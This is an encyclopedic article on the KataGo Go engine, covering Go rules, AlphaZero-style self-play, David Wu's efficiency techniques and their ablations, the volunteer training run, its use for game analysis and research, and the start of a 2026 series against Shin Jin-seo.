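# KataGo: David Wu's open-source Go engine

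## Go, self-play learning and the engines before KataGo

KataGo is a free, open-source program that plays the board game Go. David Wu released it in February 2019. In the accompanying paper, *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (revised 2020), he explained how to train a top-level Go program, starting from random play, on fewer than 30 graphics processors. Earlier projects had used thousands of chips. Volunteers have since taken over the training, and strong players, including South Korea's national team, study with KataGo. Since 2022, researchers have found ways to beat it that have little to do with playing Go well.

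### The game

Two players, Black and White, take turns placing a stone on an empty point of a 19-by-19 grid. Black goes first. Stones don't move once placed. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a chain, and the empty points next to a chain are its liberties. A player who fills the last liberty of an opponent's chain captures it and takes it off the board. The aim is to hold more of the board than the opponent when play stops.

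A group of stones is alive if the opponent can never capture it. A living group usually has two eyes, which are separate empty spaces enclosed by the group. The opponent would have to fill both to capture it, but the last stone needed to fill either one would have no liberties. Most rule sets forbid such a suicide move, and under the others the stone is removed immediately. A group that cannot get two eyes against correct play is normally dead, even while its stones are still on the board. The exception is seki, a standoff in which neither side can attack without losing its own stones. Calling a group alive or dead is a prediction about how play would continue, and a strong player can get it wrong in a complicated position.

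Captures can also produce loops. White takes a single black stone, Black takes back, and the position is the same as it was two moves ago. The ko rule forbids the immediate recapture, so Black has to play somewhere else first, ideally with a threat that White must answer. Superko extends the ban to every earlier position in the game. Positional superko bans any repeated arrangement of stones, while situational superko bans it only when the same player is to move.

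Black moves first, which is an advantage, so White receives extra points, called komi. A typical komi is 7.5, and the half point prevents ties. When players differ in strength, the weaker one takes Black and places handicap stones, usually two to nine, before White's first move. The number of stones needed for a fair game measures the gap between the players, including when one would win almost every even game.

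### Why computers count dead stones

A player may pass instead of moving, and two passes in a row end the game. Human players then agree which stones are dead, remove them and count the score. Under area scoring, the Chinese method, a player gets a point for each of their stones on the board and each empty point those stones surround. Japanese and Korean players use territory scoring, which counts surrounded points and subtracts stones lost to capture. The two methods usually produce the same winner.

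Having to agree on which stones are dead is a problem for a program that plays millions of games against itself. The rules John Tromp and Bill Taylor set out in *The game of Go* remove that need by scoring the position as it stands after two passes. Players score one for each of their stones and one for each empty point that connects, through other empty points, only to their colour. They can still agree to remove dead stones as a shortcut. Few people play by these rules, according to the British Go Association's *Comparison of Some Go Rules*, but most computer programs use them with suicide disallowed, according to notes from the University of Alberta.

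Suppose Black has walled off 20 points in a corner, with a lone white stone inside that cannot live. Two people would call the stone dead and give Black all 20 points. If both sides pass under Tromp-Taylor rules before the stone is captured, White gets one point for it and nobody gets the other 19, because they border on both colours. That is a swing of 21 points against Black. Black can prevent this by capturing the stone before passing. The extra moves don't lower Black's score under area scoring, because surrounded and occupied points count the same. The rules count dead stones because recognising them takes skill, and a score that a machine computes from a finished board should not depend on skill.

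Territory scoring has no such simple solution, because filling one's own territory loses points. KataGo's rules document therefore adds two "cleanup" phases after the passes. In the second, players get a point back for every move, so they can capture dead stones without losing points.

For his main training run, Wu used Tromp-Taylor rules, except that players did not have to capture stones inside "pass-alive" territory. An algorithm can prove that the owner of such territory would keep it even by passing forever. Everywhere else, an early pass could lose points, and one of the first attacks on KataGo relied on this.

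### The AlphaZero loop

Go has around 10^170 legal positions and roughly 250 possible moves per turn, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026). Chess programs handle a large game by combining fast search with a hand-written formula for judging positions. Nobody managed to write a good formula for Go, where the value of a group depends on stones all over the board. Go programs instead used Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which builds a tree of possible continuations. Early versions judged a position by playing random games from it to the end, and they stopped improving after reaching amateur level.

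DeepMind's AlphaGo added neural networks trained on 30 million positions from expert human games, and beat the professional Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) then introduced AlphaZero, a general version of the method that also learned chess and shogi. KataGo broadly follows the same procedure.

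Self-play learning begins with a neural network whose weights are random, so its outputs are useless at first. For any position, the network outputs a policy, which is a probability for each possible move, and a value, which is an estimate of who will win.

A search then improves on the network's guess. It consists of many playouts. Each one starts from the current position and goes down the tree, at every step taking the move with the highest total of

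V + 1.1 × P × √T / (1 + N)

where V is the average value found so far beyond that move, P is the policy's probability for it, N is the number of playouts it has already received, and T is the number received by all the moves available at that point together. (The constant 1.1 is KataGo's; other programs use slightly different ones.) When a playout runs off the end of the tree it adds one new position, the network evaluates that position, and the result enters the averages of all the moves on the way there.

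The second half of the formula is a bonus that favors moves with few playouts. Suppose a position has had 100 playouts. Move A has received 60 of them, with an average value of 0.20 and a policy probability of 0.40, so its total is about 0.27. Move B has received only 10, with an average of 0.10 and a probability of 0.30, but its total is 0.40. The next playout therefore goes to B, even though A has the higher average. B's bonus shrinks as it receives more playouts, so it keeps getting them only if its average is high enough.

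When the search stops, the share of playouts that each move received forms a new set of probabilities, π. This is normally a better guide than the raw policy because it accounts for what happens several moves later. The program picks its move from π. The same network plays both sides until the game ends and the rules determine the result z, which is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The program stores every position with its π and z.

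Training adjusts the weights θ to make this quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

(z − v)² − Σ π log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term is the error of the value v against the actual result. The second is smallest when the policy p matches the search probabilities π. The third keeps the weights from growing too large. The updated network then plays new games, with searches that start from a better first guess, and the cycle repeats. The process uses no human knowledge beyond the rules.

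Each self-play game yields a search result for every turn on which the program searches, but only one outcome, so there is far less data for training the value than the policy. Wu treated this shortage as one of the main problems to fix. The program also learns only from positions in its own games. AlphaZero and KataGo both mix random noise into the policy at the start of each search so that unlikely moves get tried. Wu went further and started a small share of games from deliberately strange openings, because mistakes in human games lead to positions that strong self-play would not normally reach.

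### Visits and Elo

The number of playouts per move, or visits, is the usual measure of how much an engine searches. With a single visit, the program plays straight from its policy. AlphaZero's training used 800 per move. *ELF OpenGo* (Tian, Ma and colleagues, 2019) used 1,600 as its standard figure and about 80,000 in games against professionals. A statement about an engine's strength means little without this number, since the same network plays much better with more search.

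Strength is usually measured in Elo, a scale on which only differences have meaning. A player rated d points above another should score 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)) of the games between them. Tian and colleagues found that doubling the visits of their finished network added about 200 Elo, so the program should win about 76% of its games against a copy of itself with half the visits.

The zero point of the Elo scale is arbitrary, ratings from separate experiments cannot be compared directly, and even a good rating is an average over the opponents that took part. Ratings that come only from self-play can be more misleading. If each new network plays only its predecessor, its rating rises whenever it wins that match, regardless of how it would do against older networks. Tian and colleagues saw this during part of their training run, when the self-play rating kept rising while a broader tournament among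 the same networks showed a loss of skill.

### The engines before KataGo

The method required enormous computing power. AlphaZero generated its games on 5,000 of Google's TPUs, chips built for neural networks, and used 64 newer ones for training. After eight hours it had surpassed the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol, and the finished program won 60 of 100 games against an AlphaGo Zero trained for three days. Wu estimated that the main Go run took about 41 TPU-years. Nobody outside DeepMind could make the same estimate for AlphaGo Zero, because its paper omitted the number of machines that played the games. DeepMind had not released the code or networks either, so outsiders could not study the programs directly.

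Facebook built ELF OpenGo, an open copy, to fix this. Tian and colleagues trained it on 2,000 graphics processors (GPUs) for about 16 days, over some 20 million games. Wu put the training at about 74 GPU-years, counting only up to the point from which the team took its final network. (This figure can't be compared directly with the 41 TPU-years, because a TPU-year and a GPU-year are different amounts of computing.) The program won all 20 of its games against four professionals from the world's top 30, including Shin Jin-seo, then ranked fifth. It had 50 seconds a move, and the humans had no time limit. The team played that match with an early prototype that it could not later reproduce, because it had changed the code during training. The published final network was about 150 Elo stronger than the prototype.

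Even so, ELF OpenGo was slow to learn ladders, which are long chases in which every move threatens an immediate capture, and it never fully mastered them. In several of the professional games, its estimate of its chance of winning dropped suddenly, in some cases because of a ladder. The professionals gained an advantage from these lapses but could not keep it.

Gian-Carlo Pascutto, a Belgian programmer, released Leela Zero in October 2017 as a near-exact replication of AlphaGo Zero. Volunteers supplied the computing power by running the self-play games on their own machines, often with more than 500 of them connected. Leela Zero needed over a year to reach the top level. In the spring of 2018 the ELF prototype beat its then-current network by 980 games to 18, a gap of about 700 Elo. Leela Zero kept training, partly on games generated with ELF's networks, and its last versions were well ahead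 of ELF's final one.

KataGo took more of its practical details from Leela Zero than from the other two. Leela Zero started with a tiny network and ended with one of 40 blocks, the repeated units that make up a network's depth. Wu also grew his network in stages, from 6 blocks to 10, 15 and 20, training each larger size on the same games until it caught up with the smaller one. Small networks run quickly, and a big one has little to learn early in training.

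KataGo's search also borrows from Leela Zero in how it values a move that has had no playouts. Such a move has no average value to use in the formula above, so KataGo takes the value of the position before the move and subtracts a penalty, which grows as the search covers more of the moves that the policy favours. In test matches, Wu also used a technique from the Leela Zero project to choose the final move based on a cautious estimate of each move's value, instead of taking the move with the most visits.

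KataGo is nevertheless a separate program. Wu wrote his own engine in C++ and trained its network from random weights. The network takes different inputs from Leela Zero's, whereas ELF's and Leela Zero's networks could run in each other's engines.

### Wu's project

Before KataGo, Wu wrote bot_Sharp, a program that plays Arimaa. Arimaa is a board game played with a chess set and designed to be hard for computers. Its community offered a standing prize for a program that could beat top human players, and bot_Sharp won it in 2015 by defeating three of them.

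Wu turned to Go around the beginning of 2018, prompted by AlphaGo and AlphaZero. On the blog of Jane Street, the trading firm where he worked, he described a research project, done outside his job, that began with experiments on neural networks for Go. According to KataGo's early documentation, many of those experiments are in GoNN, an earlier code collection that KataGo essentially continues. Much of this work needed no self-play, because he could train networks on existing games and tinker with the search. But he soon had a list of ideas that he could test only by doing at least part of a real self-play run, which was beyond a hobbyist's means.

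Jane Street lent Wu the computing power. It was enough for many short training runs and one of medium length, but far less than DeepMind or Facebook had used, so Wu could measure a technique's benefit only if it appeared early in training. When he announced the results in February 2019, he cautiously described the networks' level as "strong professional or possibly superhuman".

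## Efficiency: how KataGo learned from less computation

A self-play program is efficient if it needs little computation to reach a given strength. Efficiency is separate from final strength, which is how well the program plays once further training stops helping, and from speed of play, which is how quickly the finished program picks a move. A change can improve one of these and hurt another. In an early draft of his paper, Wu described training one copy of KataGo only on the 19-by-19 board, while the main version trained on every size from 9-by-9 upwards. The 19-by-19 copy learned slightly more slowly at first but ended up slightly stronger on that board.

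Efficiency comparisons usually count only the self-play games, because they use most of the hardware. For most of KataGo's main 2019 run, 24 graphics processors played games, two tested new networks against old ones, and one or two did the training.

### Too few results

The game results that train the value prediction are scarce. They are also noisy, because the program picks some moves partly at random to explore, and can therefore lose a game it was winning. Trudeau and Bowling (2023), in *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement*, list the scarcity of results among AlphaZero's main limitations.

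Searching less on each turn would produce more games, and so more results to train the value on, for the same computation. But the policy learns by imitating the search, and a very short search barely improves on the network's first guess. Any fixed number of playouts therefore favours either the value or the policy.

### Playout cap randomization

Wu's solution was to vary the number. At the start of the main run, KataGo gave a random quarter of its turns a full search of 600 playouts and the rest a fast search of 100. The fast searches only moved the game along, and KataGo recorded training data from the full ones. The average cost of a turn was

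0.25 × 600 + 0.75 × 100 = 225 playouts.

KataGo finishes about 2.7 games in the time a program that spends 600 playouts on every turn would take to finish one. It records a policy target on only a quarter of its turns, so it collects two thirds as many targets in that time. The extra games are worth the lost targets because KataGo has plenty of policy targets but too few finished games. Over the whole run, it recorded 241 million positions from 4.2 million games, or about 57 per game.

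### Forced playouts and policy target pruning

Self-play can also get stuck when the policy gives a good move almost no probability. The search then doesn't explore the move, so the training data never corrects the mistake. The random noise added at the start of each search is meant to prevent this, but it may not be enough. According to KataGo's methods notes, the noise amounts loosely to picking about ten legal moves and giving each an extra 2.5% probability.

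Suppose the noise raises a neglected move's probability to 0.025, and its first playout returns a poor value of −0.30. The favourite has an average value of 0.10, a probability of 0.50 and 400 playouts. Even after 600 playouts in total, the search formula scores the favourite at about 0.13 and the neglected move at 0.04, so the neglected move never gets a second playout, which might have revealed a strong continuation.

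KataGo therefore sets a minimum for every move from the current position that has received at least one playout:

n_forced = √(k × P(c) × total playouts), with k = 2,

where P(c) is the probability of move c after the noise. Here the minimum is √(2 × 0.025 × 600), or about 5.5, so the move gets six playouts instead of one. The square root keeps the cost down: a search four times as long only doubles the minimum.

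Most moves that the noise picks out are bad, and a policy trained on these extra playouts would learn to suggest them. Before storing the result, KataGo removes forced playouts that the ordinary formula would not have chosen. If the neglected move still looks bad after six playouts, KataGo prunes it back to one, then drops any move pruned to a single playout. If the extra playouts show that the move is good, they stay in the target.

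Pruning also keeps very small probabilities meaningful. In one example from the methods notes, an older network assigned a correct move a probability of only 0.008%, but this was still higher than the probability it assigned to almost every arbitrary move on the board. That difference could disappear if the network also had to predict the noise.

### Global pooling

KataGo's network is convolutional. It represents the board as a stack of grids, called channels, and each layer updates a point using only the points near it, so information travels slowly across the board. In KataGo's smallest network, which has 6 blocks, information can move at most 14 points before the network outputs a policy, but opposite edges of the board are 18 points apart. Go has many long-distance effects. For example, whether to start a ko can depend on threats in another corner.

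Global pooling is a shortcut that lets each local calculation take account of the whole position. In two or three of the blocks, and again just before the policy output, the network takes the average and the maximum of some of its channels over the whole board. It also includes a copy of the average scaled by board size, so that the same weights work on small boards. It then combines these numbers and adds the results to its other channels at every point.

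### Extra predictions

The other way to learn more from each game is to make the network predict more about it. KataGo's network predicts the opponent's next move as well as its own, which adds a term to the loss with a weight of 0.15. The search never uses this prediction. It helps only because learning it improves the internal features that the policy and value share. Facebook's earlier program Darkforest used the idea when learning from human games, and Wu believed KataGo was the first to apply it to AlphaZero-style training.

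Predicting ownership and score gives the network more to learn from than the result of each game. For each point on the board, the network predicts which player will hold it at the end, so a finished 19-by-19 game provides 361 answers besides the win or loss. The ownership predictions have a total weight of 1.5 in the loss, divided equally among the points, and the game result has the same weight. The network also predicts a probability for every possible final margin. One term of the loss rewards getting the margin exactly right, and a smoother one rewards putting most of the probability close to it.

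Wu's explanation for why the ownership target helps even a strong network, which must already have learned that whoever holds more of the board wins, is that it gives more specific feedback. Suppose the network judges a group of stones safe, but the opponent captures it and wins. If the network learns only from the result, it needs many games to learn which part of the position caused the loss. The ownership target shows exactly which stones it misjudged. Wu generalised this into a rule of thumb that when an outcome is a sum or combination of smaller events, predicting those events is likely to help. His experiments show that the targets speed up learning, but he had no formal evidence that this is the reason.

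### Go-specific inputs

AlphaZero's network received little more than the stones, the recent moves and whose turn it was. KataGo's network gets 18 grids of yes-or-no facts about the board, half of which require Go-specific code to compute. Three grids mark stones with one, two or three liberties. Four show which stones the opponent could capture in a ladder and where a move would start one. Two mark pass-alive territory. The program also has two small adjustments that help it finish games sooner.

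The ladder inputs matter because ELF OpenGo never fully mastered ladders through self-play. KataGo's network didn't have to learn to read ladders from scratch, because a conventional search works them out and supplies the results as input.

Whether KataGo still counts as learning without human knowledge depends on what that phrase means. It trained on no human games, and nobody told it which moves were good or which shapes were bad. Its extra inputs all follow from the rules, but people chose them because centuries of play had shown that they matter. The ownership target also relies on knowing how Go is scored. Wu conceded in his early draft that the inputs were arguably less in the spirit of "learning from zero". The description "no knowledge beyond the rules" fits AlphaZero better than KataGo.

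### The two runs of 2019

KataGo's first run took a week on about 30 graphics processors. With about a fifth of the self-play computation, KataGo came close to the strength of a mid-2018 Leela Zero network, which Wu rated as at least strong professional level. Leela Zero had needed 30 to 100 times as much computation as KataGo to reach amateur levels, partly because bugs had slowed the first 10–15% of its training.

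The second run, in June 2019, lasted 19 days and used at most 28 Nvidia V100 data-centre processors. It included major bug fixes, and Wu wrote on the Jane Street blog that it overtook the first run in just over three days. The increase from the first claim to the later ones is therefore partly due to bug fixes as well as to the techniques.

To check the final network's strength, Wu played three matches of 400 games against ELF OpenGo on a single V100, using ELF's own engine for its side. KataGo won 239 games when both programs had 1,600 playouts a move, and 246 with nine seconds a move, enough for ELF to make 16,000 playouts. In the third match, Wu sped up ELF by letting it evaluate positions in larger batches and cut KataGo's time to 7.5 seconds, and KataGo won 254 games. These scores imply leads of 69, 81 and 96 Elo, each with a margin of error of about 36. KataGo was modestly stronger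 with either equal playouts or equal time, so stopping at a weaker level does not explain how little computation its training took.

### What each technique contributed

Wu also ran ablations, each removing one component and lasting about two days. He rated the resulting networks and those from the main run together, using about 147,000 games.

| Removed | Elo after about two days | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|
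| Nothing (main run) | 1329 | 1.00 |
| Playout cap randomization | 1242 | 1.37 |
| Forced playouts and pruning | 1276 | 1.25 |
| Global pooling | 1153 | 1.60 |
| Opponent's reply | 1255 | 1.30 |
| Ownership and score | 1139 | 1.65 |
| Go-specific inputs and adjustments | 1168 | 1.55 |

The slowdown is how much more computation a run needed to match the main run. For instance, without the ownership and score targets, KataGo needed 1.65 times as much self-play to reach an Elo rating of 1139. Playout cap randomization clearly beat all the fixed limits Wu tried, which were 100, 150, 200, 250 and 600 playouts. Testing several limits gives better evidence than a single comparison, which could have used a badly chosen limit.

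KataGo's efficiency came from several techniques. The efficiency factors for the four that could apply to other games multiply to about 3.6, and those for the two that depend on Go multiply to about 2.6. All the tests covered only an early stage of training. In the main run, KataGo had moved from its 10-block network to the 15-block one after 1.75 days, with more than 17 days of training left. Global pooling, forced playouts and predicting the opponent's reply all made little difference at first and more later on, so their factors might have kept growing, but Wu lacked the resources to test this.

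### The factor of 50

The best-known claim about KataGo is that it learned about 50 times as efficiently as ELF OpenGo. The simplest way to calculate this is to compare GPU time. Wu put his main run at 1.4 GPU-years and ELF's at 74, a ratio of about 53. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), a paper on attacks against KataGo, lists KataGo's run as 513 V100 GPU-days. ELF also ran on V100s, so the comparison is between runs on the same type of GPU.

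Hardware time still depends on how well each team's software used its chips. Wu therefore made a second estimate by counting how often each program evaluated a position with its network during self-play. He took the cost of one evaluation to be proportional to

blocks × channels².

The channels are squared because each layer connects every input channel to every output channel. KataGo's first network had 6 blocks and 96 channels, and its last had 20 blocks and 256 channels, so by this measure an evaluation with the first took about a twenty-fourth as much computation. For ELF, Wu multiplied the number of games by their average length and by 1,600 playouts a move, then subtracted 20% because ELF would not have needed to evaluate some positions twice. This also gave a factor of about 50. The measure is crude, as Wu said, but an error of 20% or 30% would still leave a large difference.

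A larger uncertainty is what the 50 should be credited to. The six slowdowns in the table multiply to only about 9.1, which leaves a factor of more than five. Wu suspected that 9.1 was too low because the ablations were short, and he attributed some of the rest to differences in infrastructure and implementation. (Multiplying the factors also assumes that the techniques don't overlap, which nobody tested.)

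The table leaves out two other differences between KataGo and ELF. KataGo started with small networks that took less computation to run, while ELF used a 20-block network from the first game. Judging by how many games KataGo played at each size, using the largest network throughout would have required up to 1.7 times as much computation for self-play, if it had still needed the same number of games. ELF also used 1,600 playouts on every move, while Wu's ablations tested no fixed limit above 600. If 1,600 playouts wasted computation, the factor of 1.37 for playout cap randomization doesn't include that waste.

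Tian and colleagues kept most of DeepMind's settings for ELF because they wanted a faithful copy. The factor of 50 is a sound estimate of how much less computation the whole KataGo project used than ELF to reach about the same strength. It does not show that Wu's new techniques make self-play learning 50 times as efficient, or that the advantage would last in a much longer run. Wu warned that some of the techniques might need to be changed or phased out in such a run.

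KataGo's training is estimated to have been about 10 times as efficient as Leela Zero's. Leela Zero's final network had 40 blocks, twice as many as KataGo's, and the rating games gave both programs the same number of playouts even though each one took Leela Zero more computation. Wu also left out the computation used for the ELF games in Leela Zero's training data. Both choices favor Leela Zero. However, some of its training data was no longer online, so Wu had to estimate part of its computation by interpolation. The factor of 10 is probably conservative for the later part of training, but it is much less precise than the comparison with ELF.

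### Use in other programs

Wu expected several of the techniques to work outside Go, and later projects have tried them. Trudeau and Bowling added some of them to their own self-play method in Connect Four, a much smaller game. Their method did better with playout cap randomization, with forced playouts and pruning, and with both of these plus KataGo's way of branching off into alternative moves. They averaged 30 training runs for each version, but called the result "not definitive". They measured progress per training step, which is not quite the same as progress per unit of computation.

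*Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes a transformer network for Leela Chess Zero, a volunteer chess project modelled on AlphaZero. The network has extra policy and value targets to speed up training, an idea the paper credits to research in Go.

The most detailed outside test is also in chess, and its results are mixed. Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, trained a program from scratch in two and a half days on one machine with eight graphics processors. The final design includes global pooling in every second block, forced playouts with pruning, and a prediction of the next turn's policy with Wu's weight of 0.15. It also uses policy surprise weighting, which Wu added to KataGo in 2020 to train more often on positions where the search disagreed strongly with the policy. The methods notes list this technique among the larger improvements over the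 2019 runs. Braun did not measure how much each technique added to the chess program's strength.

The final design does not use playout cap randomization. Braun tried full searches of 600 playouts on a quarter of the moves and fast searches of 150 on the rest. The fast searches took up 43% of the search effort without producing main policy targets. In Go, that effort produces extra game results, which are scarce because games are long. Chess games are shorter and often have clearer outcomes, and value learning was already going well. The fast searches also finished early, leaving too few positions to keep the graphics processors busy. In one test, only 86 of 320 available slots were full.

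## Open development, playing strength and use for analysis

KataGo's code is available under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change or sell it. The project also publishes its networks and the games it trained them on, so others can train a different network on the same data without playing millions of new games.

### The volunteer run

KataGo's third run began in December 2019 and ended in June 2020, after about five months of actual training. According to KataGo's history of its early runs, the third run took 12 to 14 days to overtake the final network of the 19-day run, and it finished well ahead of Leela Zero's best 40-block networks. Since 28 November 2020, volunteers have continued training from where the third run ended.

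A volunteer opens an account and leaves a client program running on a computer with a graphics card. The client uses a recent network to play games and uploads them to a server. Most are self-play games for training, and the rest are rating games between two different networks. The project trains new networks on the self-play games, estimates the networks' Elo from the rating games, and sends stronger networks back to the clients.

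By late 2026, KataGo's training site listed 106 million training games from 1,520 users, about 25 times as many games as in the main 2019 run. A few users contribute most of the games. One has supplied nearly a tenth of the total, and in one recent week only 62 people contributed, one of whom supplied 38% of the games.

The site's Elo ratings may be slightly inflated because the networks play only other KataGo networks. The ratings also favour large, slow networks, because both sides get the same number of visits. Volunteers' hardware varies too much for a fair time limit. The project estimates that doubling a network's speed is worth 150 to 250 Elo, so a network that takes twice as long per visit needs a rating lead of about that size to match its opponent when both sides have equal time.

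### Larger networks, then transformers

By 2022, the strongest networks had received the equivalent of more than 15,000 GPU-days of training, roughly 30 times as much as the main 2019 run. In January 2022, the volunteers' clients began generating games with a 60-block network. A redesigned 18-block network matched its strength a year later and ran faster. A 28-block version followed in May 2024. It was about as slow as the 60-block network, but users' tests suggested it would beat the 18-block network even with equal time.

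Version 1.16.0, released in April 2025, changed little for ordinary players. It began recording data that could train a network to predict the value of each possible move separately, and it included optional builds for boards up to 50-by-50.

The larger changes came in 2026, and outsiders made some of them possible. In March a contributor known as hzy, sponsored by the company ZhiziGo, released a strong 28-block network trained mostly on KataGo's public data. Its training used a new optimizer, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights. A larger 40-block network from the same source followed in April, and the volunteer run started generating games with it. Version 1.16.5, in May, added the Muon optimizer to KataGo's own training code. According to the release notes, it is much faster than any optimizer the project had used before.

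Version 1.17.0, on 29 July, was the first official release to run transformers. In a transformer, any point on the board can draw directly on information from any other, which was not possible in KataGo's earlier convolutional networks. The project calls the new networks stronger and more efficient than all its earlier ones. In late August, after version 1.18.0 made them faster, the volunteer run began switching its self-play to them. Version 1.18.2 followed on 30 August. The top-rated network is now kata1-tf3-b11c768-s12382M-d6533M, a transformer with 11 blocks and 768 channels. In September the project reported a problem in how it trains transformers and was testing fixes, so this network is probably weaker than it could be.

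### Reading an analysis

Most people use KataGo to review games. For each position, an analysis program displays the engine's estimates and a list of candidate moves.

The win rate is the estimated chance that a player will win if both sides play on at roughly KataGo's level, so it can be far from the real chances of two amateurs. The score lead is an estimate of how many points ahead a player is. The ownership map shades each point of the board on a scale from −1 to +1, according to which player will probably hold it at the end. A value near zero can mean that the players are still fighting over the point or that neither will hold it.

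KataGo gives a win rate, score lead and number of visits for each candidate move. The number of visits indicates how reliable the other two numbers are. A move with five visits has barely been searched, and its estimates may change completely if the user makes KataGo search it further.

Win rate and score lead can give very different impressions of the same mistake. Suppose Black is half a point ahead near the end of a game under Japanese rules, and the program shows this after about 1,000 visits:

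| Candidate | Visits | Black's win rate | Black's score lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 950 | 93% | +0.4 |
| B | 40 | 8% | −0.4 |

Black plays B, and the win rate falls by 85 percentage points. On the graph this looks like the worst move of the game. But if the only possible results are a half-point win and a half-point loss, Black's expected margin after A is

0.93 × 0.5 − 0.07 × 0.5 = 0.43 points,

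and after B it is −0.42. The move cost less than one point. It was decisive only because the game was so close.

If Black had been 40 points ahead earlier in the game and had let a 10-point group die, the win rate would hardly have moved. A student who looked only at win rates would study the small endgame mistake and miss the dead group. Score lead is therefore usually the better guide to what a player needs to learn, although win rate is usually better for finding what decided the game.

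The score estimate also helps KataGo play when it is behind. When an AlphaZero-style program is far behind, all its moves seem to have almost the same low chance of winning, and it starts to play badly. KataGo prefers moves that lose by less, so it keeps playing sensibly. Wu wrote on the Jane Street blog that this made KataGo popular for handicap games, in which the stronger side begins far behind.

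### Rules, boards and tools

A single network handles many board sizes, any normal komi and several sets of rules. But on boards more than 30 points wide, the official networks "start to behave nonsensically", according to *Extra Networks*, KataGo's page of specially trained alternatives. A user known as Friday9i trained one of these alternatives for months on large boards, where it almost always beats the official networks. Another, trained for 9-by-9, is among the strongest at that size but can no longer judge positions on other sizes.

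KataGo has no graphical display, so most people run it through another program. KaTrain, a free desktop program for playing and reviewing games, comes with version 1.18.1 of the engine and can also contribute games to the volunteer run. The Online Go Server uses KataGo for game reviews. The review website AI Sensei switched to the strongest transformer within about a week of its release and kept its playout counts the same. AI Sensei's *transformers are here better analysis for everyone* reports fewer misreadings of complicated fights at about the same speed.

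Professionals use KataGo too, including South Korea's national team. Weaker players can find its best move hard to learn from, because they may not understand why it works. In July 2024 the project released a network trained to predict human moves. The user chooses a rank, and the network gives the moves that players of that rank are likely to make. It can also imitate professionals of a particular year.

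KataGo's human-style network lets users play against an opponent of a suitable level and pick out the mistakes worth studying. Users can leave a mistake for later if players slightly above their rank would probably make it too. The network can also guide a full KataGo search. The notes for version 1.15.3 describe a setting that keeps some human style while playing at a level that is "possibly mildly-superhuman".

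### The hardest problem

KataGo's analysis can be unreliable in positions unlike any that occur in self-play. The best-known example is problem 120 of *Igo Hatsuyoron*, a Japanese collection from 1713. Many players consider it the hardest Go problem ever composed. Huge groups race to capture each other with no margin for error, and an early choice can matter 100 moves later. People had studied it for years and published books on it without settling the answer. Go programs, including KataGo's June 2019 network, missed many of the key moves.

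In late 2019 Wu tried training KataGo on the problem. He started from the June network and used the same 28 processors for a week. About 70% of the self-play games began from the problem, and the rest were ordinary games, so the network would not lose its general skill. About one in six of the problem games started from the original position, and the others started from positions in earlier human solutions or in KataGo's own preferred lines.

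Wu did not give the program the moves that people thought were best. Solving the problem means finding the best possible score, but a program that learns only to win could ignore the exact margin. Wu set the komi in each starting position to KataGo's current estimate of the fair value, plus a little random noise, so that losing one or two points could decide the game.

During the week KataGo kept changing its preferred line, often rediscovering variations that people already knew. It took until the last few days to find the "guzumi", a very strange-looking move that people had already found. It also suggested three new moves along the main line. In the best human solution, Black won by 3 points, but with the new moves KataGo estimated that White would win by 2, or at least by 1. The margin was uncertain partly because KataGo did not yet support Japanese scoring, which can differ from area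 scoring by a point.

The answer was still not a proof. Early human study supported the new moves, but in some lines KataGo's estimates were badly wrong until someone played the moves out, and in others it needed tens of thousands of playouts to settle on the right move. Friday9i later trained a 40-block network on the problem for nearly a year, and Thomas Redecker and other researchers combined the engines' suggestions with their own extensive analysis. The experiment shows that a week of special training can correct a serious weakness in the network, though it did so for only one problem, and someone had to identify the weakness first.

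### KataGo as a measuring instrument

Researchers also use KataGo to analyze games between people. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) examines professional games from 1980 to 2026. It studies what the paper calls tension, the extent to which players leave several parts of the board unsettled at once in such a way that a move in one part affects the others.

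The measurement starts with KataGo's ownership map. The researchers divide the board into chains of stones and contested empty areas, then place an extra stone at a random empty point and see how the predicted ownership changes. They repeat this many times. Two parts of the board have a strong link if their ownership tends to change together. The strength of the link between parts i and j is

w(i, j) = e^(−d/L) × |average of Δᵢ × Δⱼ| × √(Eᵢ × Eⱼ) / 19.

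Here Δ is the change in a part's average ownership, and d is the distance between the two parts. L sets how quickly links weaken with distance, and it shrinks as the board fills up. The E terms adjust for the liberties of a chain or the size of an empty area. The tension of the whole position is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of these links, which is high when many parts of the board strongly affect one another. To compare periods, the researchers average the tension at each move number and sum these averages over the first 200 moves.

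Tension was fairly stable from 1980 to 2007. It rose after 2008, peaked in 2016–2019 and then stayed above its earlier level. The games since 2016 come close to those of Leela Zero playing itself. Cerioli and colleagues conclude that professionals learned from AI to handle more complicated positions.

The timing only partly supports this. AlphaGo did not beat Lee Sedol until 2016, eight years after the rise began. The paper links the start to early search programs such as Crazy Stone, but Go programs of that time played at amateur level, so top professionals had little apparent reason to copy them. The peak just after AlphaGo fits the explanation much better, but the study does not compare players who trained with engines with players who did not. The statistical test (R² = 0.643, p = 0.002) fits a straight line through 12 periods, so it is evidence that tension rose, but not of the cause.

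Cerioli and colleagues argue that a general improvement in play cannot explain the rise in tension, because stronger players' games have less of it. But that comparison uses games from 2018 and 2019, and most of the ranks it covers run from beginner to strong amateur. It doesn't rule out some other change in professional style after 2008. AI may well have sped up a trend already under way.

Using KataGo for the measurement could also bias the results, since its own estimates determine which areas count as unsettled. The researchers checked its ownership maps against Leela Zero's, which makes an error peculiar to KataGo less likely. However, both engines learned by self-play and may share some errors.

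### Superhuman strength and the series against Shin Jin-seo

An engine is superhuman in ordinary play if it would win a clear majority of even games against the best human players when they are trying to play good Go rather than search for faults peculiar to the engine. Any such claim should include the network, hardware and time per move, because strength depends on all three.

The most informative recent test of KataGo's strength is its three-game series against Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, in Seoul in July 2026. Shin took Black with two handicap stones in every game.

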